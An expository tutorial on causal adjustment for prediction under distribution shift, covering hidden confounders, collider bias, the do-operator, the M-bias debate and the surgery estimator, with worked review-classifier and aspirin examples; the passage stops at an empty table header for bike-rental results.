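# Causal adjustment for prediction under distribution shift

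## Distribution shift, hidden causes and causal graphs

A sentiment classifier predicts whether a review's writer was pleased. Developers build one by fitting a model to reviews already labeled positive or negative. Suppose these reviews come from Amazon and Yelp, and the Amazon ones are mostly positive. The model may then treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of a happy customer, which works until Amazon reviews turn mostly negative. Causal adjustment is one family of remedies for this kind of failure. These methods borrow from the statistics of cause and effect and aim to predict what the label would be if somebody had set the input from outside, instead of relying on whatever happened to accompany that input in the training data.

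The example and its hypothetical figures come from *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In training, 80% of the Amazon reviews are positive and 80% of the Yelp reviews are negative, so the pooled data can look balanced, with half the reviews positive and half negative. After deployment, 40% of Amazon reviews and 60% of Yelp reviews are positive, though the language people use to praise and complain need not have changed. A classifier that relied on the website alone would be right 80% of the time on the training data and 40% of the time after deployment, which is worse than random guessing.

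### Training and test distributions

The input x is the text of a review, and y is its label. The training data follow a joint distribution p_train(x, y), and the data the model is used on follow p_test(x, y). *Distribution shift* is any difference between these two distributions.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), takes no account of such a difference. It picks the model f with the smallest average loss on the training examples,

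(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty for wrong or badly calibrated predictions. With the usual loss for classifiers, a flexible enough model and plenty of data, the result approaches p_train(y | x): for each input, the share of positive labels among training cases with that input. So a model that leans on the word "Amazon" isn't malfunctioning. The word really does predict the label in the training data, and ERM rewards anything that does.

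Some shifts are fairly harmless. Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution changes, p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but the conditional distribution p(y | x) stays fixed. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where the same symptoms indicate the same diseases. A model that has learned the relation between symptoms and disease at one hospital can be used at the other, provided the training data cover the kinds of patients treated there.

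The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by p_test(x)/p_train(x). If a type of patient makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the test data, each such patient's loss is multiplied by three. Whether this helps depends on the model. If the model family contains the true p(y | x), the best model is the same wherever the inputs fall, and *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that plain maximum likelihood is then minimax optimal (roughly, no other method can guarantee a much better worst case). If the family is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, the best fit depends on where the inputs fall, and reweighting can help. However, the weights can make estimates unstable in small samples (*Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, 2026).

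The Amazon case is harder because p(y | x) changes. A bland sentence such as "ordered from Amazon, arrived Tuesday" probably came from a positive review in training but probably comes from a negative one now. Reweighting the inputs can't fix this, since the training labels for that sentence are a poor guide to the new ones. Asking what produced the text and the label helps explain how the same text can come to predict a different label.

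### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each variable on the right side of an equation gets an arrow to the variable on the left. The graph shows which variables depend on which but not how, so it contains less information than the equations.

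A *structural causal model* is a set of equations like these together with a probability distribution over the background factors the model leaves unexplained. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat each equation as a separate mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Leaving a variable out of an equation is also a substantive assumption. The equation for the meat omits the igniter, so it assumes that pressing the igniter affects the meat only through the flame.

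For the review classifier, the simplest graph has an arrow from the text X to the label Y and a *hidden confounder* U, an unrecorded common cause, with arrows to both. U might stand for the kinds of product and customer each website attracts. These influence both how satisfied the writer is and which site the review appears on, and therefore whether the word "Amazon" appears near it. The word is then a *spurious feature*, which means it predicts the label without causing it.

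The arrow from X to Y makes most sense when Y is a label that somebody assigns after reading the text. It may look odd if Y is the writer's own opinion, which presumably comes before the text. In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about photographs, since a person looks at the image and then names what is in it. They note that earlier work often drew the arrow the other way. The direction is a modelling choice, and much of what follows depends on it.

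### Chains, forks, colliders and open paths

A *path* is a sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. To *condition* on a variable is to look only at cases where it has a given value. Every path with an intermediate variable is built from three patterns, which behave differently when one conditions on the middle variable.

In a **chain**, one variable affects another through a third, as in gas level → flame → meat cooked. More gas goes with better-done meat. But if we already know how high the flame is, knowing the gas level doesn't further help us predict how well the meat is cooked, so conditioning on the flame blocks the path.

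A **fork** has a common cause in the middle. Burglaries and ice-cream sales both rise in warm months, but neither causes the other (burglaries ← temperature → ice-cream sales). Among months with the same temperature, the association disappears if temperature fully explains it. A fork also joins the word "Amazon" and the label, but nobody has recorded their common cause, so it can't be held fixed.

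A **collider** is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, like the flame in gas level → flame ← igniter. Here, conditioning can create dependence instead of removing it. If the gas is on half the time and somebody independently presses the igniter half the time, knowing whether the gas is on doesn't help predict whether the igniter was pressed. When there is no flame, three equally likely combinations remain (no gas and no press, no gas and a press, gas and no press), so the chance that somebody pressed the igniter is one in three. If we also learn that the gas was on, that chance drops to zero, so conditioning on the flame has made the two independent causes dependent. Conditioning on an effect of the flame can do the same, because raw meat, for example, is also evidence that there was no flame.

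Reddy and colleagues give the general rule that a set of conditioning variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants (variables further down the arrows) in it. An unblocked path is *open*. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the conditioning set. An open path normally means they are dependent, although two open paths can cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the absence of such cancellations as a working assumption rather than a law.

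### Seeing and setting

The equations also define intervention precisely. Suppose the grill's gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is in place. The gas level and flame are then both 3, and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone fixes the flame at low, using kerosene and a match in the encyclopedia's example. Replacing the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 represents this intervention. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3.

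The *do-operator*, written do(x), stands for this replacement. On the graph, it removes every arrow into the variable being set and keeps the other arrows. *Seeing* a low flame on a working grill is evidence that the knob is on low, but *setting* the flame low by some other means gives no evidence about the knob.

The same contrast separates p(y | x) from p(y | do(x)). Roughly, p(y | x) for the word "Amazon" is the share of positive labels among reviews that happen to contain it, whereas p(y | do(x)) is the share we would see among reviews if someone flipped a coin for each one and typed "Amazon" into those that came up heads. The word would then no longer be a clue to the product or the customer, so any remaining difference in labels between the heads and tails reviews would be the effect of the word itself, presumably close to zero. In a randomized drug trial, a coin flip likewise determines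 who takes the drug, instead of the patient's income or insurance.

The notation p(y | do(x)) is easy to misread as ordinary conditioning, but do(x) isn't an event that could occur in the original data. It's safer to think of two distributions over the same variables, one for the data as observed and one for the data under intervention, as Bartels (2026) does in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*. Normally only observed data are available, and getting from them to p(y | do(x)) takes causal assumptions and, in the cases that matter here, an adjustment formula.

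### Regimes and selection nodes

A *regime variable*, σ, labels the conditions under which data arise, such as training, deployment or intervention. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) starts from a medical treatment with three regimes: doctors give it to the patient, they withhold it, or treatment is decided as it usually would be. Data typically come from the third regime, while the decision is between the first two.

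The regime variable has no probability distribution. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), which also writes it as σ, treats it as a parameter that specifies which distribution applies, and allows regimes to be places or periods as well as interventions. In Yu and colleagues' classifier problem, σ can be "train", "test" or "do(x)".

This lets us state stability as an independence. If y is independent of σ given x, then p(y | x) is the same in every regime under consideration, so what we learn in one regime can be used in another. A predictor with this property is a *stable predictor*. The term also applies when p(y | do(x)) is the quantity that stays the same.

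Pearl and Bareinboim mark differences between populations with *selection nodes*, square nodes labelled S that point at each variable whose mechanism may differ. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people are older. An S node points at age but none points at the outcome, which represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Mao and colleagues use a selection node for bird photographs, with S = 0 in training, where waterbirds usually appear against water, and S = 1 in testing, where they often appear against land. The node points at the image but not at the label, because annotators label birds the same way in both.

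The two notations are used in nearly the same way for prediction. In both, the analyst adds a switch to the graph and checks whether an open path connects it to the label. Their philosophies differ more. Dawid reads no causal meaning into an arrow beyond the independences that the graph implies, including those that involve the regime, while Pearl and Bareinboim begin from equations and mechanisms. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of causal frameworks, says that both approaches emphasize mechanisms that an intervention leaves unchanged, and that the difference is Dawid's refusal to use unobservable counterfactual quantities.

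Covariate shift is the easy case because its graph, with the regime switch σ added, is the chain σ → X → Y. Conditioning on X blocks the chain, so p(y | x) doesn't depend on the regime.

When there is a hidden confounder, we have to specify where the change enters the causal graph. Yu and colleagues draw the arrow from σ into X, so the influence of U on the input may change arbitrarily, while the distribution of U and the way X and U together produce the label stay the same. Reddy and colleagues let the distribution of U shift. In the review example, the first assumption would fit if the same customers and products were spread differently over the two websites, and the second would fit if the customers or products had changed. We can't tell from the training data alone which of these will happen.

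### Two senses of "causal feature"

In machine learning, "causal feature" has two meanings that are easily confused. A feature may be a cause of the label in the world, so that changing it would change y, or a cause of the model's output, so that changing it would change the prediction, ŷ = f(x). Every feature that f depends on is a cause of ŷ, whether or not it also causes y.

A word can affect a classifier's output without affecting the label. Deleting "Amazon" from a review may well flip the prediction, but it doesn't change how pleased the customer was. Yu and colleagues created a case of this by attaching strings like "amazon.xxx" to common words in reviews. The strings had no bearing on anyone's opinion, but an ordinarily trained model's scores fell steeply when the researchers weakened the link between string and label in the test data. A model can also ignore something that does affect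 the label.

Deletion tests of this kind show what a model relies on, which helps in finding shortcuts. They can't show whether the model should rely on a feature, because that depends on how the labels were produced. Causal adjustment concerns the causes of the label, and the y in p(y | do(x)) is the label itself, not the model's prediction.

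## Why conditioning on confounded features makes a predictor unstable

In the review example, suppose deployment changes only how the hidden confounder U (the kind of product and customer) affects the text X. Then p(y | x) usually changes too, even though the mechanism that generates the label stays the same.

### Averaging over the hidden cause

If U takes discrete values, the law of total probability gives

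p(y | x; σ) = Σᵤ p(y | u, x; σ) p(u | x; σ).

This is an average of the label's probability over the possible values of U, weighted by how likely each value is for a case with input x.

The first factor doesn't depend on the regime σ. Two paths lead from σ to the label, σ → X → Y and σ → X ← U → Y. Once we know both x and u, X blocks the first path and U blocks the second, so we can drop σ:

p(y | x; σ) = Σᵤ p(y | u, x) p(u | x; σ).

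The second factor conditions on x alone. X is a collider on σ → X ← U, so conditioning on it opens that path. Bayes' rule shows where the regime comes in:

p(u | x; σ) = p(x | u; σ) p(u) / Σᵤ′ p(x | u′; σ) p(u′).

Deployment changed the term p(x | u; σ). In effect, the model uses the word "Amazon" to infer the product and the customer, then predicts the label from that inference. The inference was good on the training data, but the same word is now associated with a different mix of products and customers.

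Yu and colleagues state in a proposition that if the regime changes only the mechanism that produces X, the training conditional p(y | x) in general differs from the test conditional p*(y | x). Mao and colleagues have a matching proposition for photographs. The confounder in their graph is a hidden "concept vector" that affects both the photograph and its label. Conditioning on the photograph opens a path from the selection node S through the concept vector to the label, so a classifier trained on p(y | x) isn't *transportable*, meaning it can't be carried over unchanged to the new setting.

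Mao and colleagues state the inequality without "in general", which makes it a little too strong. If U adds no information about the label once we know x, the last factor can change by any amount without affecting the prediction. The prediction for a given x also stays the same if p(x | u) changes by the same proportion for every u. Suppose a new app put half of all instances of "Amazon" into lower case at random. The capitalized word would become half as common among every kind of customer, but it would be as good a clue to the kind of customer as before. These are special cases, though, and a developer who can't observe U has no easy way to tell whether one of them applies.

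The distribution of U may change as well. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues call this confounder drift in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026). In their example, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If patients become sicker on average, the observed link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment's effect at each level of severity is unchanged. In the formula, p(u) now depends on σ too. Barboza and colleagues point out that p(y | do(x)) also changes, because it averages over the confounder's distribution. So the argument for p(y | do(x)) as a stable target assumes that this distribution stays fixed while the confounder's influence on the input changes.

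### A binary example

Let U, X and Y each be 0 or 1, with P(U = 1) = 0.5 and

p(y = 1 | x, u) = 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.5u.

X has a real effect on the label, adding 0.3 to the probability that y = 1, and the confounder U adds 0.5. X equals U with probability 0.9 in training but only 0.1 at test.

Consider cases with x = 1. The label's probability is 0.9 if u = 1 and 0.4 if u = 0, in both regimes. In training, 90% of these cases have u = 1, so

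p(y = 1 | x = 1; train) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

At test only 10% of them do:

p(y = 1 | x = 1; test) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45.

The same calculation for x = 0 completes the picture.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| P(U = 1 given x = 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| p(y = 1 given x = 1) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| P(U = 1 given x = 0) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| p(y = 1 given x = 0) | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The association between x and the label changes sign between training and test. In training, the proportion of positive labels is 0.85 when x = 1 and 0.15 when x = 0. At test, it is 0.45 when x = 1 and 0.55 when x = 0. The causal effect of x is the same in both, with x = 1 raising the probability of a positive label by 0.3. A classifier that predicts y = x is right 85% of the time in training but 45% of the time at test, where predicting the opposite would be right 55% of the time.

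This failure is also hard to notice because only the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Half of the inputs and half of the labels are 1 in both regimes, so monitoring the inputs alone or the overall rate of positive labels would not reveal the shift. Importance weighting wouldn't help either, since p_test(x)/p_train(x) equals 1 for both values of x.

With a binary confounder, the change in the prediction is a product of two terms:

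Suppose a binary confounder U affects both the features x and the label y, and p(y = 1 | x, u) is the same in training and test. A predictor that conditions only on x estimates p(y = 1 | x), which averages p(y = 1 | x, u) over the training distribution of U given x. Between training and test, p(y = 1 | x) changes by [p(y = 1 | x, u = 1) − p(y = 1 | x, u = 0)] × [P(U = 1 | x; test) − P(U = 1 | x; train)]. This change is nonzero whenever y still depends on U given x and the distribution of U given x shifts, so a predictor that fits the training data perfectly can still be wrong at test time.

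For x = 1 this is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4, the drop from 0.85 to 0.45. The first factor measures how much the confounder matters once we know the input. The second measures how much the relationship between the input and the confounder has shifted. Instability is severe only when both are large, so we can't judge it from the strength of the confounding alone.

### Aspirin, chest pain and prescribing policy

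So far the feature has been a cause of the label. The same problem arises with other kinds of feature, and it can leave a predictor with nothing safe to use. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from two recorded facts, whether the patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Their graph has these arrows:

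- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking → aspirin (smoking also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers)
- lung cancer → chest pain
- aspirin → chest pain (aspirin relieves it)
- hospital policy → aspirin

Nobody has recorded who smokes. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the biology is the same everywhere, so the selection node represents prescribing policy.

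Suppose the tool uses aspirin as a feature. On the path lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← policy, aspirin is a collider, so conditioning on it makes the diagnosis statistically dependent on the policy. At a hospital that gives aspirin mainly to smokers, a patient who takes it is probably a smoker and so at higher risk of lung cancer, but at a hospital that gives it to nearly everyone, taking aspirin is only weak evidence of smoking.

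Using chest pain alone doesn't avoid this. Chest pain is an effect of aspirin, so conditioning on it partly opens the same path. It is also itself a collider on the path lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin ← policy. Suppose, as an extreme case, that lung cancer always causes chest pain unless the patient takes aspirin, which always stops the pain. The absence of pain then rules out lung cancer where nobody takes aspirin, but gives no information about it where everybody does.

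Using both features closes the second path, because aspirin blocks it, but leaves the first one open. The only stable set of features is therefore the empty set. The tool would have to give every patient the same probability, the overall rate of lung cancer. That prediction has little diagnostic use, and it too would be unstable if the rate differed between hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this problem by treating aspirin as though someone had set it from outside, which lets the tool keep using both features.

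If smoking were also recorded, a predictor that conditions on smoking, aspirin and chest pain would be stable, because smoking blocks the first path and aspirin blocks the second. Whether aspirin is safe to use therefore depends on which other variables we know.

### How large is the effect?

An open path shows that a prediction can depend on the regime, but not how strongly. Arguably, the dependence created by colliders is usually small.

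The argument comes from a dispute about *M-bias*, named after the shape of the graph. In one much-discussed example, researchers studying whether smoking causes lung cancer consider adjusting for seat-belt use. Seat-belt use might reflect two hidden attitudes, one toward social norms (which also affects smoking) and one toward health (which also affects lung cancer). This creates the path smoking ← attitude to norms → seat-belt use ← attitude to health → lung cancer. If the two attitudes are independent, the path is closed unless the researchers adjust for seat-belt use.

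Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the resulting bias for linear models whose variables all have mean 0 and variance 1. In their model the treatment has no effect on the outcome, so any estimated effect is bias. Let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the four arrows, in order along the path. After adjustment, the size of the bias is

|abcd| / (1 − (ab)²).

Because the formula multiplies the four strengths, the bias is only 0.0016 when each is 0.2 and 0.0082 when each is 0.3. But it grows quickly with the strengths, reaching 0.32 when each is 0.7, which is close to the largest common value the model permits. Ding and Miratrix consider such near-deterministic cases rare in the social sciences.

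Ding and Miratrix also doubt that the pure M-shape is common. In the seat-belt example, income and family background probably influence both attitudes. If a variable like seat-belt use also affects the treatment and outcome directly, failing to adjust for it leaves ordinary confounding. When every arrow in that case has a coefficient of 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and about 0.0017 with it. They conclude that, for linear systems, adjusting for everything recorded before treatment is reasonable except in extreme cases.

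Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted Ding and Miratrix's analysis but not their conclusion. Pearl estimated that M-bias is roughly 21–33% as large as the confounding bias that arises when the two hidden causes are correlated, for correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, and 94–137% as large for correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. These percentages look slightly too high. Pearl's own formula gives about 20–30% and 69–92%, so the two biases are still comparable when correlations are strong. Pearl also objected that Ding and Miratrix concentrated on positive correlations, where the two biases partly cancel. With some combinations of signs, they add up instead.

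In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, Thoemmes (2015) checked this by computing both biases for millions of combinations of positive and negative strengths. For M-shapes with correlated hidden causes, adjusting made little difference in 81% of combinations, increased the bias by at least 0.05 in 13% and reduced it by at least 0.05 in 6%. When the adjusted variable was also a confounder but the hidden causes were independent, adjusting usually helped. These results come from a grid of hypothetical models, so they don't estimate how often adjustment increases bias in real studies.

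The size of the bias also depends on the structure of the path. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda et al., 2024) reports that M-bias is typically under 5%, but can reach 10–25% when variables interact or are very common. When the exposure and the outcome both affect the collider directly, the bias can be as large as ordinary confounding and can even reverse a conclusion. Maternal smoking, for instance, can appear to protect babies of low birth weight from death, and one proposed explanation is that low birth weight is a collider.

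Yu and colleagues cite Ding and Miratrix to support their method, arguing that the influence of the collider paths in their more detailed graph "should be limited" unless the test environment changes drastically. That may well be right for moderate shifts. But the M-bias results are about the error in an effect estimated within one population, with modest correlations along a path of four arrows. The bias can be worse for a predictor under distribution shift. In the simple graph, the path σ → X ← U → Y has only three arrows, and the regime acts directly on the collider. In the binary example, the correlation between X and U goes from 0.8 in training to −0.8 at test, far outside the range where these biases are negligible.

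Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin problem, varying how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use, and compared ordinary regression on all the recorded features with two stable methods. The regression's error grew quickly as the test hospitals differed more from the training hospitals, while the stable methods' errors barely changed. Close to the training conditions, however, the regression was the most accurate of the three. Conditioning on a confounded feature is often the better choice if the shift is going to be small, but developers rarely know in advance how large it will be.

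### Why more data from the same regime doesn't help

A larger training set reduces random error, but not the error caused by the shift. In the binary example, the estimate of p(y = 1 | x = 1) has a standard error of about 0.036 with 100 training cases at x = 1, and about 0.0004 with a million. Both estimates center on 0.85, the correct value for the training regime. The test value is 0.45, so the extra data only give a more precise estimate of a number that no longer applies. More data wouldn't remove Ding and Miratrix's biases either, since their formulas already assume ample data.

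The training data also can't reveal the problem. In a second world, U has no effect on the label and p(y = 1 | x) = 0.15 + 0.7x. Its training distribution is the same as in the binary example, with p(y = 1 | x) equal to 0.85 for x = 1 and 0.15 for x = 0, and x = 1 half the time. No number of (x, y) pairs can therefore distinguish the two worlds. But after the shift, the right prediction for x = 1 is 0.45 in the first world and still 0.85 in the second. Mao and colleagues prove a related result, that p(y | do(x)) can't be computed from the graph and the distribution of images and labels alone, because different causal models fit the same data but give different values for p(y | do(x)).

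Yu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the unstable factor p(u | x; σ) can be corrected directly, for example by preparing for the worst distribution reasonably close to the training one. Without a record of U, neither factor in the sum can generally be recovered from the data, and it's hard to define "reasonably close" for a variable nobody has measured. Preparing for the worst case may also be needlessly pessimistic if the real shift is small.

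In one of their experiments, they planted artificial cues in reviews, and the advantage of their causal method over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew, becoming insignificant at around 7,000 examples per class. This is consistent with the argument above. A review contains plenty of real evidence about sentiment, and a model can presumably learn to use it better with more examples. If the wording nearly determines the label, the confounder adds little, and the first term in the product is close to zero. More data can bring a model closer to p_train(y | x), which helps when that conditional is fairly stable. In the binary example, it is unstable however much data is collected.

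Labeled data from a second regime can help. If X equaled U with probability 0.7 in that regime, the share of positive labels at x = 1 would be 0.75, which would rule out the unconfounded world. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) combines labeled data from several regimes with a proxy, a recorded variable that carries indirect information about U. The proxy may be imperfect, meaning that different values of U can produce the same proxy distribution. The method still has to assume that the distribution of the inputs, proxy and outcome given U is the same in every regime.

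## Predicting as if the input had been set by intervention

An ordinary predictor is unstable under hidden confounding because it weights the confounder's possible values by p(u | x), and a new regime can change those weights. We could instead keep the same sum but use weights that ignore the input:

p(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ p(y | u, x) p(u).

Setting x by intervention removes the arrow U → X, so x no longer carries information about u, and the prediction weights each value of u by its overall frequency. For a review containing the word "Amazon", the prediction averages over all kinds of products and customers, not just those that tended to occur with that word in training.

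### Why this target is stable

The argument makes four assumptions:

- The label doesn't cause the input.
- The label's distribution given the input and the confounder, p(y | x, u), is the same in every regime.
- The confounder's own distribution, p(u), is the same in every regime.
- It makes sense to talk about setting x.

How the confounder shapes the input, p(x | u; σ), may change in any way at all.

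In regime σ, the label's distribution under do(x) is Σᵤ p(y | u, x; σ) p(u; σ). By assumption, neither factor depends on σ, so this distribution is the same in every regime. The term that does depend on σ, p(x | u; σ), is not in the sum. On the graph, do(x) deletes the arrows σ → X and U → X, which leaves σ unconnected to any other variable. Mao and colleagues prove the same result for photographs, where backgrounds and other nuisance factors may change freely provided that the labelling process and the distribution of the hidden concepts stay fixed.

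This alone doesn't justify predicting with p(y | do(x)). The right prediction for a case drawn from the test data is still p(y | x; test), which is guaranteed to equal p(y | do(x)) only if the input and the confounder are independent at test. So we also need to know whether the training data determine p(y | do(x)), and how well p(y | do(x)) predicts when the input and the confounder are dependent at test.

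### The training data don't determine it

In the binary example, the confounder adds 0.5 to the probability of a positive label and the input adds 0.3. The formula gives p(y = 1 | do(x = 1)) = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. For x = 0 it gives 0.35.

But a world in which U has no effect on the label can produce the same training data, and there p(y = 1 | do(x = 1)) is 0.85. In a third world, the input has no effect on the label. X still equals U with probability 0.9, and the label is positive with probability 0.9375 if u = 1 and 0.0625 if u = 0. The share of positive labels in training is again 0.85 for x = 1 and 0.15 for x = 0, yet p(y = 1 | do(x)) is 0.5 for both inputs. The three worlds have the same distribution of (x, y) pairs but different values of p(y = 1 | do(x = 1)), namely 0.65, 0.85 and 0.5, so the pairs do not identify p(y | do(x)).

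The data narrow the interventional probability a little, to between 0.425 and 0.925. Half the training cases already have x = 1, so setting x to 1 would leave their labels unchanged, with 85% of them positive. The data don't show how the other half would respond. The lower bound assumes that none of them would be positive, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would.

Further assumptions can sometimes make it possible to find the interventional predictor from training data. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) uses a single training distribution and assumes a structural model in which the causal predictor has the same mean squared error at every predicted value. It reweights the data according to the predictions to create artificial environments, and penalizes predictors that violate this property. Such a condition does not help in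 the binary example, which is so symmetric that both the training conditional and the interventional predictor satisfy it. The training conditional has a mean squared error of 0.1275 at both of its predicted values, and the interventional predictor has 0.1675 at both of its own. Adjustment formulas rely on different assumptions, such as that the confounder is recorded or that parts of the input play different causal roles.

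### Stable predictions can still be poor

Suppose we know the interventional values. The table compares them with the training conditional and a predictor that ignores the input. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the label that occurred, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Probability of y = 1 at x = 1 and x = 0 | Training log loss | Test log loss |
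|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditional, p(y given x) | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| Interventional, p(y given do(x)) | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The interventional predictor is somewhat less accurate in training and avoids most of the loss in accuracy at test, but it still does worse at test than a predictor that ignores the input. It captures the causal effect correctly, but the confounder's influence at test is in the opposite direction and more than cancels that effect.

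It also makes the same yes-or-no decisions as the training conditional, favouring a positive label when x = 1 and a negative one when x = 0, so the two are equally accurate in each regime. The improvement comes entirely from lower confidence, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

The ranking of the three predictors depends on how far the test regime is from the training regime. Let q be the probability that X equals U at test. With the other numbers unchanged, the training conditional has the lowest log loss when q is above about 0.72, the interventional predictor when q is between 0.35 and 0.72, and the constant when q is below 0.35. The test regime here has q = 0.1, so the constant has the lowest loss.

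Perhaps we should judge a predictor by its worst case over all the regimes that might arise, rather than by one unlucky regime. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) gives such a result for squared error. The outcome is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ combines the hidden confounder with noise and has mean zero. Changing how X arises doesn't change ξ, so f has the same error, E[ξ²], in every regime. Suppose that at least one possible regime makes X independent of the confounder. In that regime any other function g has error E[ξ²] + E[(f(X) − g(X))²], which is at least as large. No function therefore has a lower worst-case error than f, which is what it means for f to be *minimax optimal*.

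This doesn't generally carry over to classifiers, as the binary example shows. A label that can only be 0 or 1 generally can't equal a function of the input plus an error that is unaffected by the input. As q falls from 1 to 0, the interventional predictor's mean squared error rises from about 0.15 to 0.30, whereas a constant prediction of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25. The constant prediction therefore has the lower worst-case error, even though the possible regimes include q = 0.5, where X and U are independent.

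### The surgery estimator

So far the intervention has set the whole input, but often only part of the input has an unstable mechanism. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' lung-cancer example, only aspirin prescribing differs between hospitals. Their *surgery estimator* treats each patient's actual aspirin value as if an intervention had set it, and still uses chest pain as ordinary evidence.

Write T for cancer, C for chest pain, A for aspirin and K for smoking. Once we set A, the other variables have the joint distribution P(K) P(T | K) P(C | T, A). Summing over K turns the first two factors into P(T), so

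P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) P(C | T, A).

The sign ∝ means we still have to rescale the results for "cancer" and "no cancer" to add up to one. We can estimate both factors without any record of smoking. The ordinary conditional P(T | C, A) is proportional to P(T | A) P(C | T, A). Here P(T | A) is the cancer rate among patients with the same aspirin status, which depends on who gets prescriptions. Surgery differs only in replacing this rate with the overall cancer rate.

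Suppose 10% of patients have cancer (all numbers here are invented). Among patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain without aspirin and 40% with it. Among the others, 20% have pain without aspirin and 5% with it. For a patient in pain, the surgery estimator gives a 47% chance of cancer if the patient takes aspirin and 31% if not, since pain that persists despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer. Now suppose a hospital prescribes aspirin mainly to smokers, so that 20% of the patients who take it have cancer. For a patient in pain on aspirin there, the ordinary conditional is 67%, while the surgery estimator still gives 47%. The 67% is correct for that hospital, but a tool that learned it would be wrong elsewhere.

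The general procedure needs a causal graph in which somebody has marked the recorded variables whose mechanisms may vary. Call these M. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a subset Z of the remaining features.
2. Check whether the training distribution determines P(T | Z, do(M)). An existing procedure, the *ID algorithm*, either returns a formula made of ordinary probabilities or reports that there isn't one.
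3. If there is a formula, fit its terms with any suitable statistical model and measure the loss on held-out data from the training environment.
4. Repeat the check with the arrows into T removed as well. This sometimes yields a formula when the previous check fails, and it is necessary if T's own mechanism varies.
5. After trying every subset, keep the predictor with the lowest loss.

The search tries every subset of the candidate features, so ten features mean 1,024 subsets. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the search is sound (any predictor it returns is stable) and complete (if it returns nothing, no stable predictor of this type exists). It is sound because setting M cuts every arrow through which the environment enters. The method works whenever selecting a stable subset of features would, and also in some cases, like the aspirin problem, where the only stable subset is empty.

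These guarantees depend on the graph being correct. If hospitals differ in more than prescribing policy, a predictor that is stable according to the graph may not be stable in practice. The search also ranks candidates by their loss in the training environment, and the ranking could be different in a new one. The search correctly fails on the simple graph, where the whole input has an unstable mechanism and shares a hidden cause with the label.

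Subbaswamy and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which makes the surgery estimator minimax optimal for squared error when it uses all the features. The first is that the estimator equals an ordinary conditional distribution given some subset of the features. The second is that, given the other features, the prediction does not depend on the value M is set to, as when M affects T only through a recorded intermediate variable. The aspirin predictor in the paper's leading example satisfies neither condition, so these theorems don't establish whether it is minimax optimal.

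#### Simulations and bike rentals

The aspirin simulations included two stable methods, the surgery estimator and a method that selects a stable subset of features. The correct subset was empty, but in 70% of 500 runs the second method kept every feature, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression.

A second simulation varied the effect of smoking on cancer. The overall cancer rate then varies too, so no set of predictors is stable, not even the empty set. The surgery estimator drops P(T) and uses only P(C | T, A). Its error again barely changed, though ordinary regression was still the most accurate near the training environments. The surgery estimator was trained on 1,000 examples from one environment, while the other methods were trained on 10,000 from ten environments. But this was close to the most favourable test possible, because the data came from the same graph that the researchers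 gave to the method.

For a test on real data, they predicted hourly bike rentals (on a square-root scale) from temperature, "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity, using 17,379 records. They trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the fourth. The true graph is unknown, so they assumed that unrecorded features of the time period influence both weather and rentals, and that the mechanisms behind temperature, wind and humidity change with the season. The comparison included *anchor regression*, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The table gives mean squared errors.

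| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Surgery estimator |
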